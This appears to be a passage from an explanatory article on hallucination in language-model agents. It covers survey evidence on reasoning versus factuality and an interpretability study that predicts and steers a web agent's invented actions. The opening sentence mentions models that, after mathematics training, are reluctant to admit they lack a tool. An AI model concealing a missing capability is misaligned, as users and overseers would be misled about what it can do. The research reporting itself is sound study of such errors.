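This account explains well why training on mathematics could make a model reluctant to admit that it lacks a tool. It doesn't explain the gap between 41.4% and 90.2%, because both versions received the same rewards. Written reasoning may strengthen the effect of the rewards, if a model that can reason at length is better at learning whatever the rewards encourage.

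Yu and colleagues are more sceptical of the wider claim that better reasoning makes models less factual. They reviewed 58 sources and found none that established that one specific change improved reasoning and reduced factual reliability with all else equal. Some sources compared models that also differed in their training data or rewards. Others only observed which reasoning texts contained a wrong fact, or didn't measure reasoning ability separately. In one comparison of 12 pairs of models, all four pairs that had learned from worked examples before reinforcement learning improved on both factual tests, while the three trained by reinforcement learning alone got worse on one of them. The survey's standard is demanding, and Yu and colleagues note that the question remains open when studies fail to meet it. Inventing a tool is also a different error from misremembering a fact, so the survey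 doesn't refute the training experiment.

### Reading the model before it acts

The alternatives so far all check what the model has written, but researchers can also look for signs of hallucination in its internal activations before it writes anything. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of possible actions on the page and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. For example, when asked to find a used Tesla, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop".

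A simple statistical readout of the activations could often predict that the model was about to invent an action. Given one invented action and one valid one, it ranked the invented action as riskier about 80% of the time, before the model had produced any tokens. The researchers then used a similar readout, taken when the model starts to name the page element, to push the activations towards valid actions. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into inventions. At those rates, about 10% of all actions would still be invented, nearly half of them because of the correction.

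The readout depended on the prompt's layout. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, the readout's predictions became much less accurate and the correction lost much of its effect. They also couldn't trace the error to a small part of the network. The best combination of changes to individual components fixed only 8.9% of the inventions.

A program can catch every error of this kind much more simply, whatever the layout, by checking whether the chosen action is on the list. It could also prevent the model from writing anything else, though an agent that needed a search box might then click something useless. When Aghzal and colleagues removed the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented one in 38% of cases and chose another listed action in the rest. Reading activations would be more useful for detecting false beliefs about a page, which no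 list of actions can expose, but the researchers trained their readout only on errors that can be identified from the list.
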